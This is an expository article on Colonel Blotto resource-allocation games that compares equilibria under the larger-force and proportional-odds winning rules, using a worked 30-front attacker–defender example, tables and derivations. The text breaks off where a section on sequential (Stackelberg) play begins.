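# Larger force or better odds: how the winning rule on each front changes the advantage a defender needs

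## Setting up the problem with two sides, many fronts and two winning rules

A Colonel Blotto game is a mathematical model of a contest in which two sides each divide a limited resource among several targets, known as fronts or battlefields. The resource may be soldiers, money, staff time or computing power. The outcome on each front depends on how much each side has put there, and each side wants to win as many fronts as it can. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in their survey *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, give presidential campaigns, patent races and the defence of computer networks as examples. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, recommend the game to engineers, who may have to spread a few intrusion sensors over a large industrial network while an attacker looks for gaps.

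The last part of the model is a rule for how spending on a front affects who wins there. Most of the literature assumes either that the larger force wins outright or that extra spending only improves the odds. The same two budgets lead to different losses under these two rules, so a defender must know which one fits its situation before it can work out how large an advantage in resources it needs.

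### Budgets, fronts and what each side wants

An attacker with $A$ units and a defender with $D$ units compete on $n$ fronts. The attacker chooses nonnegative amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that add up to at most $A$, and the defender chooses nonnegative amounts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that add up to at most $D$. Units are of the same kind on both sides and can be divided as finely as either side likes. Each side knows both totals but commits to its own division before seeing the other's. Unused units are worth nothing (Kovenock and Roberson use the phrase "use-it-or-lose-it"), so neither side has a reason to hold any back. The defender has no walls or home ground, so its only possible advantage is a larger budget.

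Every front has the same value and counts as one. If $p(x_j, y_j)$ is the attacker's chance of winning front $j$, the number of fronts it can expect to win is the sum of these chances:

$$W = p(x_1,y_1) + p(x_2,y_2) + \dots + p(x_n,y_n).$$

Suppose there are four fronts and the attacker is certain to win one, has an even chance on another and a 25% chance on each of the remaining two. Then $W = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2$. The loss share, $W/n$, is the expected fraction of fronts that the defender loses, which here is one half. The attacker tries to maximize the loss share and the defender tries to minimize it. Since one side wins every front that the other loses, their expected numbers of wins always add up to $n$. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game, and the two sides have nothing to bargain over.

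The expected number of lost fronts is an average, so it doesn't show how much the losses vary. A defender that always loses two fronts out of four has the same loss share as one with an even chance of losing all four or none. The average would be a poor guide for a defender that could survive two losses but not four.

The fronts are also independent, meaning that what happens on one does not affect another. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, analyse a conflict where this fails, a missile attack on a base that relies on a single radar. If the attacker destroys the radar, every missile it then sends at the base gets through. The basic game also excludes several other features, which Kovenock and Roberson treat separately. In some conflicts a side needs a majority of the fronts, as a presidential candidate does within each state, and in others the attacker needs only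 one breach to succeed. The two also consider spending that strengthens all fronts at once, such as on a command centre, which a defender does not have to divide among the fronts.

### Two winning rules

The function $p$ is the winning rule, known in the literature as a contest success function. It takes what the two sides have committed to a front and returns each side's probability of winning it.

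Under the larger-force rule, also known as the auction or all-pay rule, whoever spends more on the front wins it with certainty. For an attacker with $x$ units against a defender with $y$,

$$p(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > y \\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } x = y \\ 0 & \text{if } x < y. \end{cases}$$

The name "all-pay" comes from a type of auction in which the losing bidders also pay their bids. A side that loses a front likewise does not get its units back.

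Papers differ on the middle line, which covers tied fronts. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, split a tied front's value equally, as above, whereas Paarporn and Marden award all ties to one named player. The choice seldom matters. Kovenock and Roberson's main result for this winning rule holds under a range of tie-breaking conventions, although they need ties to go to the stronger side when its budget is exactly $n$ times the weaker side's.

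Under the proportional-odds rule, also known as the lottery rule, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on the front:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{x}{x+y}, \qquad \text{with } p(0,0) = \tfrac12.$$

Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the units there, as if every unit were a lottery ticket and a single draw decided the winner.

If the defender places 3 units on a front and the attacker places 1, the defender wins for certain under the larger-force rule. Under the proportional-odds rule, the defender wins with probability $3/(3+1)$, or 75%, which leaves the attacker a 25% chance.

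| Attacker's units, against 3 | Attacker's chance, larger-force rule | Attacker's chance, proportional-odds rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 2.9 | 0% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.1 | 100% | 50.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 100% | 75% |

Suppose the defender has 3 units on a front. Under the larger-force rule, an attacker with 2.9 units does no better than one with none, and 9 units achieve no more than 3.1. The attacker gains only by exceeding the defender's level, so knowing that level is extremely valuable. Under the proportional-odds rule, the attacker's chance of winning rises gradually. The first unit adds 25 percentage points, the second 15 and the third 10, with smaller gains after that. Knowing that the defender has 3 units rather than 2.9 therefore helps very little. The one exception is an empty front, where any force, however small,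 is certain to win.

Kovenock and Roberson offer two readings of the larger-force rule. It may describe a contest in which luck plays little part, or it may reflect a modelling decision to include every factor that matters in the spending figures and leave nothing to chance. The proportional-odds rule leaves a great deal to chance, which softens competition. The formula $x/(x+y)$ can also describe shares of a prize, a use that Paarporn and Marden distinguish from the lottery. For example, two firms that advertise in the same town may divide its customers in proportion to their spending. A side that cares only about averages values a guaranteed quarter of a front and a 25% chance of the whole front equally, so the calculations are the same for both uses.

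### Fixed plans, randomised plans and equilibrium

A side can choose a fixed amount for each front (a pure strategy, in game theory), or it can choose probabilities and draw the amounts at random, always within its budget (a mixed strategy). An opponent who has studied a randomised plan knows how often each front will be weak, but not which fronts will be weak in a given contest.

A small game under the larger-force rule shows why the sides randomise. Each side has 3 units for three fronts, and one side always places 1 unit on each. An opponent who knows this can abandon the first front and place 1.5 units on each of the other two, winning two fronts out of three. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) generalises this argument to any game with equal forces and more than two fronts. Whatever fixed plan one side adopts, the other can abandon a front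 where the first has placed forces and use the units this frees to slightly outnumber it on every other front. The losing side would then do better to change its plan, for instance by copying its opponent and tying on every front, so no pair of fixed plans is stable.

A pair of plans that does last is an equilibrium: neither side can gain by changing its own plan while the other side keeps to its plan. Write $L(s,t)$ for the loss share when the attacker uses plan $s$ and the defender plan $t$. The pair $(s^*, t^*)$ is an equilibrium if

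$$L(s, t^*) \;\le\; L(s^*, t^*) \;\le\; L(s^*, t) \qquad \text{for every possible } s \text{ and } t.$$

The left-hand inequality guarantees that if the defender plays $t^*$, no attacker with the given budget can push the expected loss above $L(s^*,t^*)$, even if the attacker knows the defender's plan. The right-hand inequality guarantees that if the attacker plays $s^*$, the expected loss will not fall below the same value. In a constant-sum game, all equilibria have the same value of $L$, even when their plans differ, so we can speak of the loss share for a given pair of budgets.

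It is not obvious that an equilibrium exists, because the jump at ties in the larger-force rule can break the conditions of the standard existence theorems. Bichler and Ghosh point out that two earlier papers relied on theorems whose conditions can fail in this game, and they prove directly that the two sides' best guarantees meet at one value.

The equilibrium loss share is what a defender can secure against the best possible attacker. Actual attackers may be careless or badly informed, so it is not a forecast of what they will achieve.

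### Origins of the two games

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921, with the larger-force rule. According to Boix-Adserà and colleagues, his paper was the first in game theory to describe pure and mixed strategies. He considered it one of the simplest games in which the ways of playing form a "doubly infinite continuum", because with three fronts a player can choose two of the amounts freely and the budget determines the third. Paarporn and Marden credit the 1921 work with equilibrium plans for equal budgets on three equal fronts, while Boix-Adserà and colleagues date that solution to a 1938 book by Borel and Jean Ville.

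The military version dates from after the Second World War. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a RAND Corporation memorandum for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner (1950) have Colonel Blotto and an unnamed enemy attack a set of hills "simultaneously and in full force". Blotto gains the value of each hill where his force is larger, loses that value where the enemy's is larger, and receives nothing for a tie. This scoring makes the game zero-sum but doesn't change Blotto's aim. If he takes 20 of 30 equal hills and the enemy takes 10, he scores +10, and he maximises that score by taking as many hills as he can. Grometstein and Shoham trace the colonel to a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who wrote as though readers already knew the character, and from there to a 1933 puzzle book by Hubert Phillips.

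Gross and Wagner solved the game for two hills with any budgets, and for any number of equally valued hills when the two budgets are equal. They did not solve it for unequal budgets on three or more hills, which is the case that matters to a defender with an advantage. According to Paarporn and Marden, that case remained unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved it for fronts of equal value. Work on more general versions continues. Bichler and Ghosh present a method that computes approximate equilibria for any budgets and any front values in a practical number of steps, which they say had been an open problem.

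The proportional-odds version came from marketing. Lawrence Friedman, who worked for M&M's Candies, wanted to know how a firm should divide its advertising budget among sales areas and media when a competitor is doing the same. Friedman's *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958) sets out several models with different assumptions about how advertising affects sales. In the one that Kovenock and Roberson take up, the budgets are fixed, as in Borel's game, but the lottery rule decides each front. This rule seems more natural for advertising, since a firm that outspends its rival by one dollar in a town would hardly expect to capture every customer there.

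### The running example

Let there be 30 fronts of equal value. The attacker has 30 units and the defender 90. The defender advantage, written $\rho$, is the defender's total divided by the attacker's:

$$\rho = \frac{D}{A} = \frac{90}{30} = 3.$$

The ratio is the natural measure because neither winning rule depends on the size of the units. If both sides had ten times as much, 300 against 900, they could multiply every amount in their plans by ten, and every chance of winning would stay the same.

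A defender advantage of 3 lies between two simpler cases. At $\rho = 1$ the sides are in identical positions, and each expects to win 15 fronts under either rule. At $\rho = 30$ the defender has 900 units and can put 30 on every front, as many as the attacker has in total. The defender then loses nothing under the larger-force rule, where ties go to the defender, but still expects some loss under the proportional-odds rule, because an attacker that puts any units on a front has a chance of winning it.

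A defender with 90 units lies between these points. It needs to know how many of the 30 fronts it should expect to lose, and how far $\rho$ must rise above 3 before it loses fewer. On average the defender has 3 units per front and the attacker has 1, the same amounts as in the single front worked out above. But the attacker can leave most fronts alone and send 5 or 10 units to the few it chooses.

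## Solving the game when the larger force wins each front

Suppose the defender in the running example spreads its 90 units evenly, 3 to a front, and the attacker knows it. Under the larger-force rule, the attacker can win any front by sending slightly more than 3 units. It can win nine fronts this way with a little over 27 units, leaving too few to win a tenth. If ties went to the attacker, exactly 3 units would be enough to win a front, and it could win ten.

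In general, an even defence puts $D/n$ units on each front, so an attacker with $A$ units can outspend it on about

$$\frac{A}{D/n} = \frac{nA}{D} = \frac{n}{\rho}$$

fronts. The loss share is therefore about $1/\rho$, or one third in the example.

An uneven fixed plan does no better than an even one once the attacker knows it. The nine weakest fronts cannot average more than 3 units each, so they hold at most 27 in total, and the attacker always has enough units to take all nine. Some uneven plans do much worse. A defender that abandoned five fronts to put 3.6 units on each of the other 25 would lose 13 fronts, because the attacker could take the five empty ones with very few units and still have enough left to win eight more.

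The attacker cannot rely on a fixed plan either. A defender that knew where the attacker's 30 units were going could send slightly more to each of those fronts and lose nothing. Kovenock and Roberson note that no pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium for any defender advantage from 1 up to $n$. Both sides have to randomise, which cuts the defender's loss to five fronts.

### Roberson's solution

The theorem that Brian Roberson proved in 2006 applies to games with at least three fronts of equal value, where the defender advantage is at least 1 and less than $n/2$. With 30 fronts that means any $\rho$ from 1 up to 15, so the running example is well inside the range. The theorem describes what each side does on a single front:

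- The defender draws an amount between 0 and $2D/n$, with every amount in that range equally likely.
- The attacker sends nothing with probability $1 - A/D$. With probability $A/D$ it draws an amount from the same range as the defender.

If $F(x)$ is the probability that a side puts $x$ units or fewer on the front, then for $x$ between 0 and $2D/n$

$$F_{\text{defender}}(x) = \frac{x}{2D/n}, \qquad F_{\text{attacker}}(x) = \left(1-\frac{A}{D}\right) + \frac{A}{D}\cdot\frac{x}{2D/n}.$$

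In the example, the defender puts between 0 and 6 units on each front, with an average of 3. The attacker stays away from each front with probability two thirds. It contests 10 fronts on average and sends an average of 3 units to each, which uses up its 30 units.

On a front that the attacker contests, both sides draw from the same range, so each has an even chance. The loss share is the chance that the attacker turns up multiplied by one half:

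$$\frac{A}{D}\times\frac12 = \frac{1}{2\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 3$, this is one sixth, or 5 fronts out of 30. The attacker contests as many fronts as it could have won against a known, evenly spread defence, but it now loses half of them.

These are the only distributions for a single front that can occur in equilibrium, so a defender that varies its amounts only a little gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it draws between 2 and 4 units for each front instead of between 0 and 6. The average is still 3, but an attacker that knows the range can send 4 units to each of seven fronts and be sure of winning them all.

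### Checking that neither side can gain

Bichler and Ghosh give a short proof that these plans form an equilibrium. It considers each side's best reply to the other's plan.

Take the attacker first. If the defender's amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, then $x$ units win the front with probability $x/6$, as long as $x$ is no more than 6. Every unit therefore buys one sixth of a front, wherever the attacker spends it, and units beyond the sixth on any front buy nothing. The attacker has 30 units, so it can expect at most 5 fronts. It gets the same 5 by sending 6 units to each of five fronts or 1 unit to each of thirty. For general budgets, the number of fronts it can expect to win is

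$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min\left\{\frac{x_j}{2D/n},\,1\right\} \;\le\; \frac{n}{2D}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j \;\le\; \frac{nA}{2D} = \frac{n}{2\rho}.$$

Now keep the attacker's plan fixed and let the defender choose. If it puts a positive amount $y$ on a front, up to 6, it holds the front with probability

$$\frac23 + \frac13\cdot\frac{y}{6}.$$

The first term is the chance that the attacker stays away, and the second is the chance that it comes with less than $y$. Over 30 fronts the first terms add up to 20, and the second terms add up to $90/18 = 5$ however the defender divides its units. The defender can therefore hold at most 25 fronts on average. Putting more than 6 units on a front wastes the excess. Leaving a front empty is also a mistake, because if the attacker stays away too, the defender ties there instead of winning.

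The even defence of 3 units per front would also hold 25 fronts against this attacker. Its weakness appears only when the attacker learns about it and responds.

### Why only the weaker side leaves fronts empty

The attacker has an average of 1 unit per front. If it covered every front with a random amount between 0 and 2, the defender could win all thirty by putting slightly more than 2 units on each, using little more than 60 in total. To have a chance, the attacker must sometimes send amounts as large as the defender's largest. It has enough units to do this on only a third of the fronts, and it chooses them at random so that the defender cannot tell which ones to reinforce.

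The defender cannot copy this approach. If it regularly left fronts empty, the attacker could win them by sending a tiny amount to every front. The defender therefore puts something on every front, though often not much. In the example, five fronts on average get less than 1 unit each.

Kovenock and Roberson call the attacker's approach "guerrilla warfare" and the defender's "stochastic complete coverage". In Friedman's solution for the proportional-odds rule, both sides instead spread fixed amounts over every front.

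*The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) explains the two plans in terms of opportunity cost, which arises because a unit sent to one front can't be used on another. This also explains why the defender makes every amount in the range equally likely. If some amounts gave the attacker a better chance of winning per unit, the attacker would concentrate on them, and the defender would have to adjust.

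With these values per unit, each front resembles a separate all-pay auction. A unit wins the attacker one sixth of a front, so a front is worth 6 units to the attacker. An extra unit saves the defender only one eighteenth of a front, so a front is worth 18 units to the defender. In such an auction, the attacker is the weaker bidder and sends nothing with probability $1 - 6/18$, which is the two thirds in Roberson's theorem.

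### Keeping the plan within the budget

The theorem describes one front at a time, but a side has to choose amounts for all thirty together, within its budget. If the defender drew each amount separately, the total would exceed its budget of 90 half the time. It can't make up for this by spending less at other times because, as Bichler and Ghosh point out, a total that never exceeds the budget and equals it on average must equal it every time.

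In the running example, both sides can do this by pairing fronts. The defender divides the 30 fronts into 15 pairs. For each pair, it draws a number $u$ evenly from 0 to 6, then puts $u$ units on one front and $6-u$ on the other. Each front's amount is then drawn evenly from 0 to 6, and the total is always $15 \times 6 = 90$. The attacker picks ten fronts at random, arranges them in five pairs and splits 6 units within each pair in the same way, which uses exactly 30 units.

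Learning which fronts form a pair would not help the attacker. The expected number of lost fronts is a sum over single fronts, so it depends only on the distribution of units on each front. Roberson and Kvasov make the same point about joint plans in general, noting that the links between fronts matter to a player only because its amounts must fit the budget. The links can still affect how much the number of losses varies from one contest to the next.

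Simple pairing fails when the numbers do not divide evenly, such as when the defender has an odd number of fronts. Bichler and Ghosh give a general procedure. It first chooses at random which fronts will receive units. It then combines fronts into groups until at most four random amounts remain, and draws those amounts so that they always add up to the budget. Finally, it divides each group's amount among the fronts in that group. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of fronts.

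The procedure also works when some fronts are worth more than others, provided both sides agree on the values and no single front accounts for more than $1/(2\rho)$ of the total. With $\rho = 3$, the most valuable front may be worth up to one sixth of the total. The defender draws up to a maximum proportional to each front's value, and the attacker still wins $1/(2\rho)$ of the total value.

The randomised defence depends on keeping the drawn amounts secret. If the attacker sees them before it moves, it can attack the weakest fronts first. Since the amounts run evenly from 0 to 6, the weakest fraction $q$ of the fronts holds an average of $3q$ units each, and winning all of them takes about $30q \times 3q = 90q^2$ units. Setting this equal to the attacker's 30 units gives $q \approx 0.58$, so the defender loses about 17 fronts, far more than the nine or ten it would lose with a known even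 defence.

### Budgets outside the main range

When the defender is the weaker side, the two sides swap plans. The defender leaves fronts empty at random and can expect to hold a share $\rho/2$ of them all. With 15 units against 30, for example, $\rho$ is one half and the defender can expect to hold a quarter of the fronts, or 7.5 of the 30 fronts. This result holds for $\rho$ above $2/n$.

For a strong defender, the formula $1/(2\rho)$ stops applying once $\rho$ passes $n/2$. At $\rho = 15$ the defender has 450 units and draws between 0 and 30 for each front, so the top of its range equals the attacker's entire budget. The attacker contests two fronts on average. If the defender were any stronger, the formula would require the attacker to send more than its 30 units to a single front. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, describe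 the weaker side as focusing on smaller and smaller random subsets of fronts as its relative budget falls, until it can shrink them no further.

Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to the original article, gives the loss share for $\rho$ between $n/2$ and $n-1$ as

$$\frac{2}{n} - \frac{2\rho}{n^2}.$$

The attacker can secure this much by picking two fronts at random and dividing all its units between them at random. A front where the defender has $y$ units, with $y$ no more than $A$, falls with probability $\frac{2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{y}{A}\right)$. Adding these probabilities over all the fronts gives an expected $2(1 - \rho/n)$ lost fronts, which is the formula above multiplied by $n$. The defender matches the attacker's whole budget on some fronts, chosen at random, and draws a smaller amount for the rest. At $\rho = 20$, it puts 30 units on any given front with probability one third.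 This makes the front safe only if the defender wins ties, so the tie rule matters more here than in the main range.

According to Paarporn and Marden, the loss falls in infinitely many steps as $\rho$ rises from $n-1$ to $n$. It reaches zero at $\rho = n$.

### The General Lotto game

The Blotto game is hard to solve largely because every draw must fit within the budget. The General Lotto game requires only that a side's average spending stay within budget. A side can then draw the amount for each front separately, because it may exceed its budget in some draws if it spends less in others. This rule would suit a defender that can overspend one week and save the next. It also reasonably approximates a strict budget when there are very many fronts, because the variations in separate draws mostly cancel out.

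In the General Lotto game, a defender at least as strong as the attacker loses a share $1/(2\rho)$ of the total value, and a weaker defender holds a share $\rho/2$. The number of fronts and their values make no difference, as long as the two sides agree on the values. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) show that if the sides value the fronts differently, the game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the budgets alone may no longer determine the result.

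The table compares the two games for 30 equal fronts and an attacker with 30 units. Above $\rho = 15$, the Blotto column assumes that the defender wins ties at the attacker's full budget.

| Defender's units | Defender advantage (ρ) | Fronts lost, Blotto | Fronts lost, General Lotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 90 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 450 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
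| 600 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 870 | 29 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 30 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two games agree exactly up to $\rho = n/2$. Above that, the General Lotto game overstates the defender's losses, because it lets the attacker occasionally send more units than it owns. Paarporn and Marden regard it as an accurate approximation of Blotto when there are ten or more fronts. That is fair if the error is counted in fronts, since it never grows much beyond half a front. But at $\rho = 29$ the defender's losses in General Lotto are more than seven times those in Blotto, which matters to a defender that wants to lose almost nothing.

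The approximation is popular because it makes harder problems solvable. One of these concerns a defender that cannot hide everything it has.

### Resources placed in public

Some defences are easy to observe. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, give the example of antivirus software, whose capabilities are mostly fixed and well known. An attacker is less likely to know the location of intrusion-detection systems, which the defender can move. In their model, the defender first places $P$ units, which are visible to the attacker and cannot be moved later. Both sides then allocate their remaining units in secret, as in a General Lotto game. On each front, the defender's visible and hidden units count together against the attacker's units there.

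The best way to place the public units is in proportion to the value of each front, which means evenly when the fronts are equal. Paarporn and Marden present the resulting payoffs in their survey. If $D$ is the defender's total, public and hidden together, and is at least as large as $A$, their formula for the loss share simplifies to

$$\frac{A}{D + \sqrt{D^2 - P^2}}.$$

With no public units, this is $A/(2D)$, the usual $1/(2\rho)$. With only public units it is $A/D$, or $1/\rho$, the same as for a known even defence. For the running example the formula gives these losses:

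| Public units, out of 90 | Hidden units | Fronts lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 5.00 |
| 30 | 60 | 5.15 |
| 45 | 45 | 5.36 |
| 60 | 30 | 5.73 |
| 81 | 9 | 6.96 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 |

Every unit the defender makes public increases its losses, but by very uneven amounts. Revealing half the budget adds about a third of a front to its losses, while revealing the last 9 units adds three fronts. Even a small hidden reserve is valuable because the attacker doesn't know which fronts it protects. An attacker that sends just enough to beat the public units will lose wherever the defender has added hidden ones, and if it sent more to each front, it could contest fewer of them.

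Paarporn and colleagues conclude that hidden resources are at least twice as effective as public ones, based on comparing a defender that has only hidden units with one that has only public units. If the defender's hidden units at least equal the attacker's budget, it would need exactly twice as many public units to do equally well. In the example, it would need 180 public units to match 90 hidden ones. The ratio is higher for a weaker defender. With 15 hidden units against an attacker's 30, the defender holds a quarter of the fronts, and it would need 40 public units, or 2.7 times as many, to hold the same share. Public units alone achieve nothing until they outnumber the attacker's budget, because up to that point the attacker can see what is on every front and beat all of it.

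Public units may still be worth buying if they are cheaper than hidden ones. Suppose the defender has a budget of 90, hidden units cost 1 each and public units cost one half. The defender can buy 90 hidden units or 180 public ones, and either choice gives a loss of 5 fronts. The best combination is 120 public units and 30 hidden ones, which reduces the loss to 3.75 fronts. Paarporn and colleagues find that the best plan always includes some hidden units, however cheap the public ones are. At equal prices, the defender should buy only hidden units.

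## Solving the game when the odds follow spending

Under the proportional-odds rule, the defender in the running example doesn't need to keep its amounts secret. Even if it announces that it will put 3 units on every front, the attacker can't do better than to send 1 unit to each. The attacker then has a 25% chance of winning each front and expects to win 7.5 of the 30. Under the larger-force rule, the same defender has to keep its amounts secret to hold its losses to 5 fronts.

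### Friedman's theorem

Let front $j$ have value $v_j$ to both sides, and let $V$ be the total value of all the fronts. Friedman found that in equilibrium each side divides its budget in proportion to these values:

$$x_j = A\,\frac{v_j}{V}, \qquad y_j = D\,\frac{v_j}{V}.$$

The attacker's chance is then the same on every front, and it equals the attacker's share of all the resources in the game:

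$$\frac{x_j}{x_j+y_j} = \frac{A}{A+D} = \frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

This is also the loss share. It depends only on the defender advantage, not on the number of fronts or their values.

Suppose one front is worth 10 and the other 29 are worth 1 each. The defender puts about 23 units on the valuable front and 2.3 on each of the others, while the attacker sends about 7.7 units to the valuable front and 0.77 to each of the others. Both sides commit ten times as much to the valuable front as to any other, so it falls just as often as the rest.

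In *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, Duffy and Matros (2015) state that this equilibrium is the only one and extend it to any number of players. Each player wins a share of the value equal to its share of the total resources. Two independent attackers with 15 units each would therefore win 3.75 fronts apiece, and the defender would lose 7.5 fronts in total, the same number it loses to one attacker with 30 units.

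### Deriving the result from equal returns

In equilibrium, a little extra spending must bring a side the same return on every front, because otherwise the side could gain by moving some spending from one front to another. Robson (2005) uses this condition in *Multi-Item Contests* to solve a more general version of the game.

The return on extra spending is the derivative of the expected value won. Write $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_D$ for the returns that the attacker and defender get on every front:

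$$\frac{v_j\,y_j}{(x_j+y_j)^2} = \lambda_A, \qquad \frac{v_j\,x_j}{(x_j+y_j)^2} = \lambda_D.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives $y_j/x_j = \lambda_A/\lambda_D$. The right-hand side is the same for all fronts, so the defender outspends the attacker by the same factor everywhere. Since the amounts add up to $D$ and $A$, that factor must be $D/A$, or $\rho$. Substituting $y_j = \rho x_j$ into the first equation gives

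$$x_j = \frac{\rho}{\lambda_A(1+\rho)^2}\,v_j,$$

so the attacker's spending is proportional to value, and so is the defender's.

In the running example, each extra unit gains the attacker 3/16 of a front or saves the defender 1/16. An extra unit is worth three times as much to the attacker as to the defender, the same ratio as under the larger-force rule.

Robson's version also covers fronts where one side has a natural advantage. He multiplies the attacker's spending on a front by a factor $\alpha$, so the attacker's chance of winning it becomes $\alpha x/(\alpha x + y)$. The defender still outspends the attacker by the factor $\rho$ on every front, but both sides now spend most where the contest is closest. Suppose the attacker's units count triple on 15 of the 30 equal fronts, making those contests even. The attacker sends 1.14 units to each of those fronts and 0.86 to each of the others,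 while the defender sends 3.43 and 2.57. The defender's expected loss rises from 7.5 fronts to 11.25.

### Why a fixed plan is safe

Equal returns identify the best plan here because each extra unit on a front adds less than the one before. Without diminishing returns, the worst plan could also have equal returns. Against 3 units, the attacker's return on extra spending is 0.33 fronts per unit when it has nothing on the front, 0.19 when it has 1 unit there and 0.08 when it has 3. If it has more on one front than on another, it gains by evening them out.

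It follows that the attacker's average chance against an even defence can never exceed its chance when it spends the average amount everywhere:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{30}\frac{x_j}{x_j+3} \;\le\; 30\times\frac{1}{1+3} = 7.5.$$

This holds for every attack with 30 units, even if the attacker knows the defender's plan. The attacker can likewise guarantee an expected loss of at least 7.5 by sending 1 unit to every front, because the defender also faces diminishing returns and cannot lower the loss further however it divides its 90 units. Neither side can improve on these plans, so they form an equilibrium.

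Varying the defence only makes it worse. Suppose the defender puts 2 units on half of the fronts and 4 on the other half. An attacker that doesn't know which are which can send 1 unit to each front and win a third of the weak ones and a fifth of the strong ones, or 8 fronts in all. An attacker that does know can adjust its amounts. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, describe this as a process like pouring water. The attacker spends first where the return is highest, until the return there falls to the level of the next-best fronts, and then spends on all of these together. For fronts of equal value, their formula for the best reply to a known defence is

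$$x_j = \frac{(A+D)\sqrt{y_j}}{\sum_k \sqrt{y_k}} - y_j,$$

provided the result is positive on every front. Here the attacker sends 1.31 units to each weak front and 0.69 to each strong one, and wins 8.14 fronts. Knowing the exact defence therefore gains it only 0.14 of a front. Under the larger-force rule, an attacker with the same information would take 14 of the weak fronts for certain.

The attacker leaves a front alone only if the defence there is far above average. A defender who puts 20 units on one front and divides the other 70 evenly among the remaining 29 saves the first front but weakens all the others. The attacker ignores the strong front and wins, on average, 30% of the 29, or 8.7 fronts.

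### Concentration against the even defence

An attacker that divides its 30 units equally among $k$ fronts, each with 3 defending units, expects to win

$$k\times\frac{30/k}{30/k+3} = \frac{10k}{10+k}$$

fronts. This number rises with every front it adds.

| Fronts attacked | Units on each | Chance on each | Expected fronts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 91% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 15 | 83% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 6 | 67% | 3.33 |
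| 10 | 3 | 50% | 5.00 |
| 15 | 2 | 40% | 6.00 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 33% | 6.67 |
| 30 | 1 | 25% | 7.50 |

The 91% in the first row is the attacker's chance of winning one front after spending its entire budget there. The thirtieth unit on that front adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of winning it, while a first unit on an untouched front would add 25. By concentrating, the attacker gives up almost seven-eighths of the fronts it could have expected to win.

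Concentration makes sense for an attacker that cares about only one particular front. But then the two sides value the fronts differently, and an even defence may be the wrong one. An attacker that needs only one breach, on any front, should still spread its units. If the draws on different fronts are independent, spreading them over two fronts gives it a 97% chance of at least one win, and spreading them over all 30 gives it a 99.98% chance.

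The best plan also changes if a side needs to win a majority of the value. Duffy and Matros give an example with five fronts, one worth 3 and four worth 1 each. A side that holds the large front needs just one of the others for a majority, and a side without it needs all four. Each side would put 3/7 of its budget, or 43%, on the large front to maximise the expected value it wins. Two sides with equal budgets would put 7/11 there, or 64%, to maximise their chances of a majority. With unequal budgets, a fixed-plan equilibrium may not exist. Duffy and Matros prove that one exists with three fronts as long as neither side has more than three times the other's budget, and the running example is exactly at that limit.

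### Full coverage on both sides

Kovenock and Roberson call Friedman's solution "deterministic complete coverage". Unlike under the larger-force rule, the attacker has no reason to leave randomly chosen fronts empty, because 1 unit against 3 still wins a quarter of the time.

Leaving a front empty hurts the defender under either rule. If it abandons one front and spreads its 90 units over the other 29, the attacker can take the empty front with a negligible amount and still expect to win a quarter of the rest. The defender's expected loss rises from 7.5 fronts to 8.25. The attacker loses less from its mistakes. If it skips one front and spreads its units over the other 29, its expected wins fall by only 0.06 of a front.

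Robson finds that a modified form of the rule can lead one or both sides to stay out of some fronts. Kovenock and Roberson point out that these absences are fixed, unlike the attacker's random absences under the larger-force rule.

*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) tested both solutions on 128 students at Purdue University. In each pair, one player divided 200 tokens among eight boxes and the other divided 120. Each student played 15 rounds under each rule. The table gives the share of boxes that the weaker player won.

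| Winning rule | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional odds | 37.5% | 36% |
| Larger force | 30% | 29% |

The weaker players did better under proportional odds, as the theory predicts. Under this rule, the stronger player should put exactly 25 tokens in each box and the weaker player 15, but fewer than half of the allocations matched these figures. The match barely improved between the first five rounds and the last five, although the amounts became less spread out.

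The close match in winnings is therefore weaker support for the theory than it looks, because moderate errors barely reduce winnings under this rule. Against an opponent with 15 tokens in each box, a stronger player that put 20 in half of the boxes and 30 in the other half would win 61.9% of them, compared with 62.5% if it put 25 in each. Chowdhury and colleagues did find that players who spread their tokens less evenly won fewer boxes under proportional odds, whereas uneven spending generally went with higher winnings under the larger-force rule.

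### Who moves first

So far, both sides have committed their units at the same time. Often, though, the defender must commit first, and the attacker can see the defender's allocation before choosing its own. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower.

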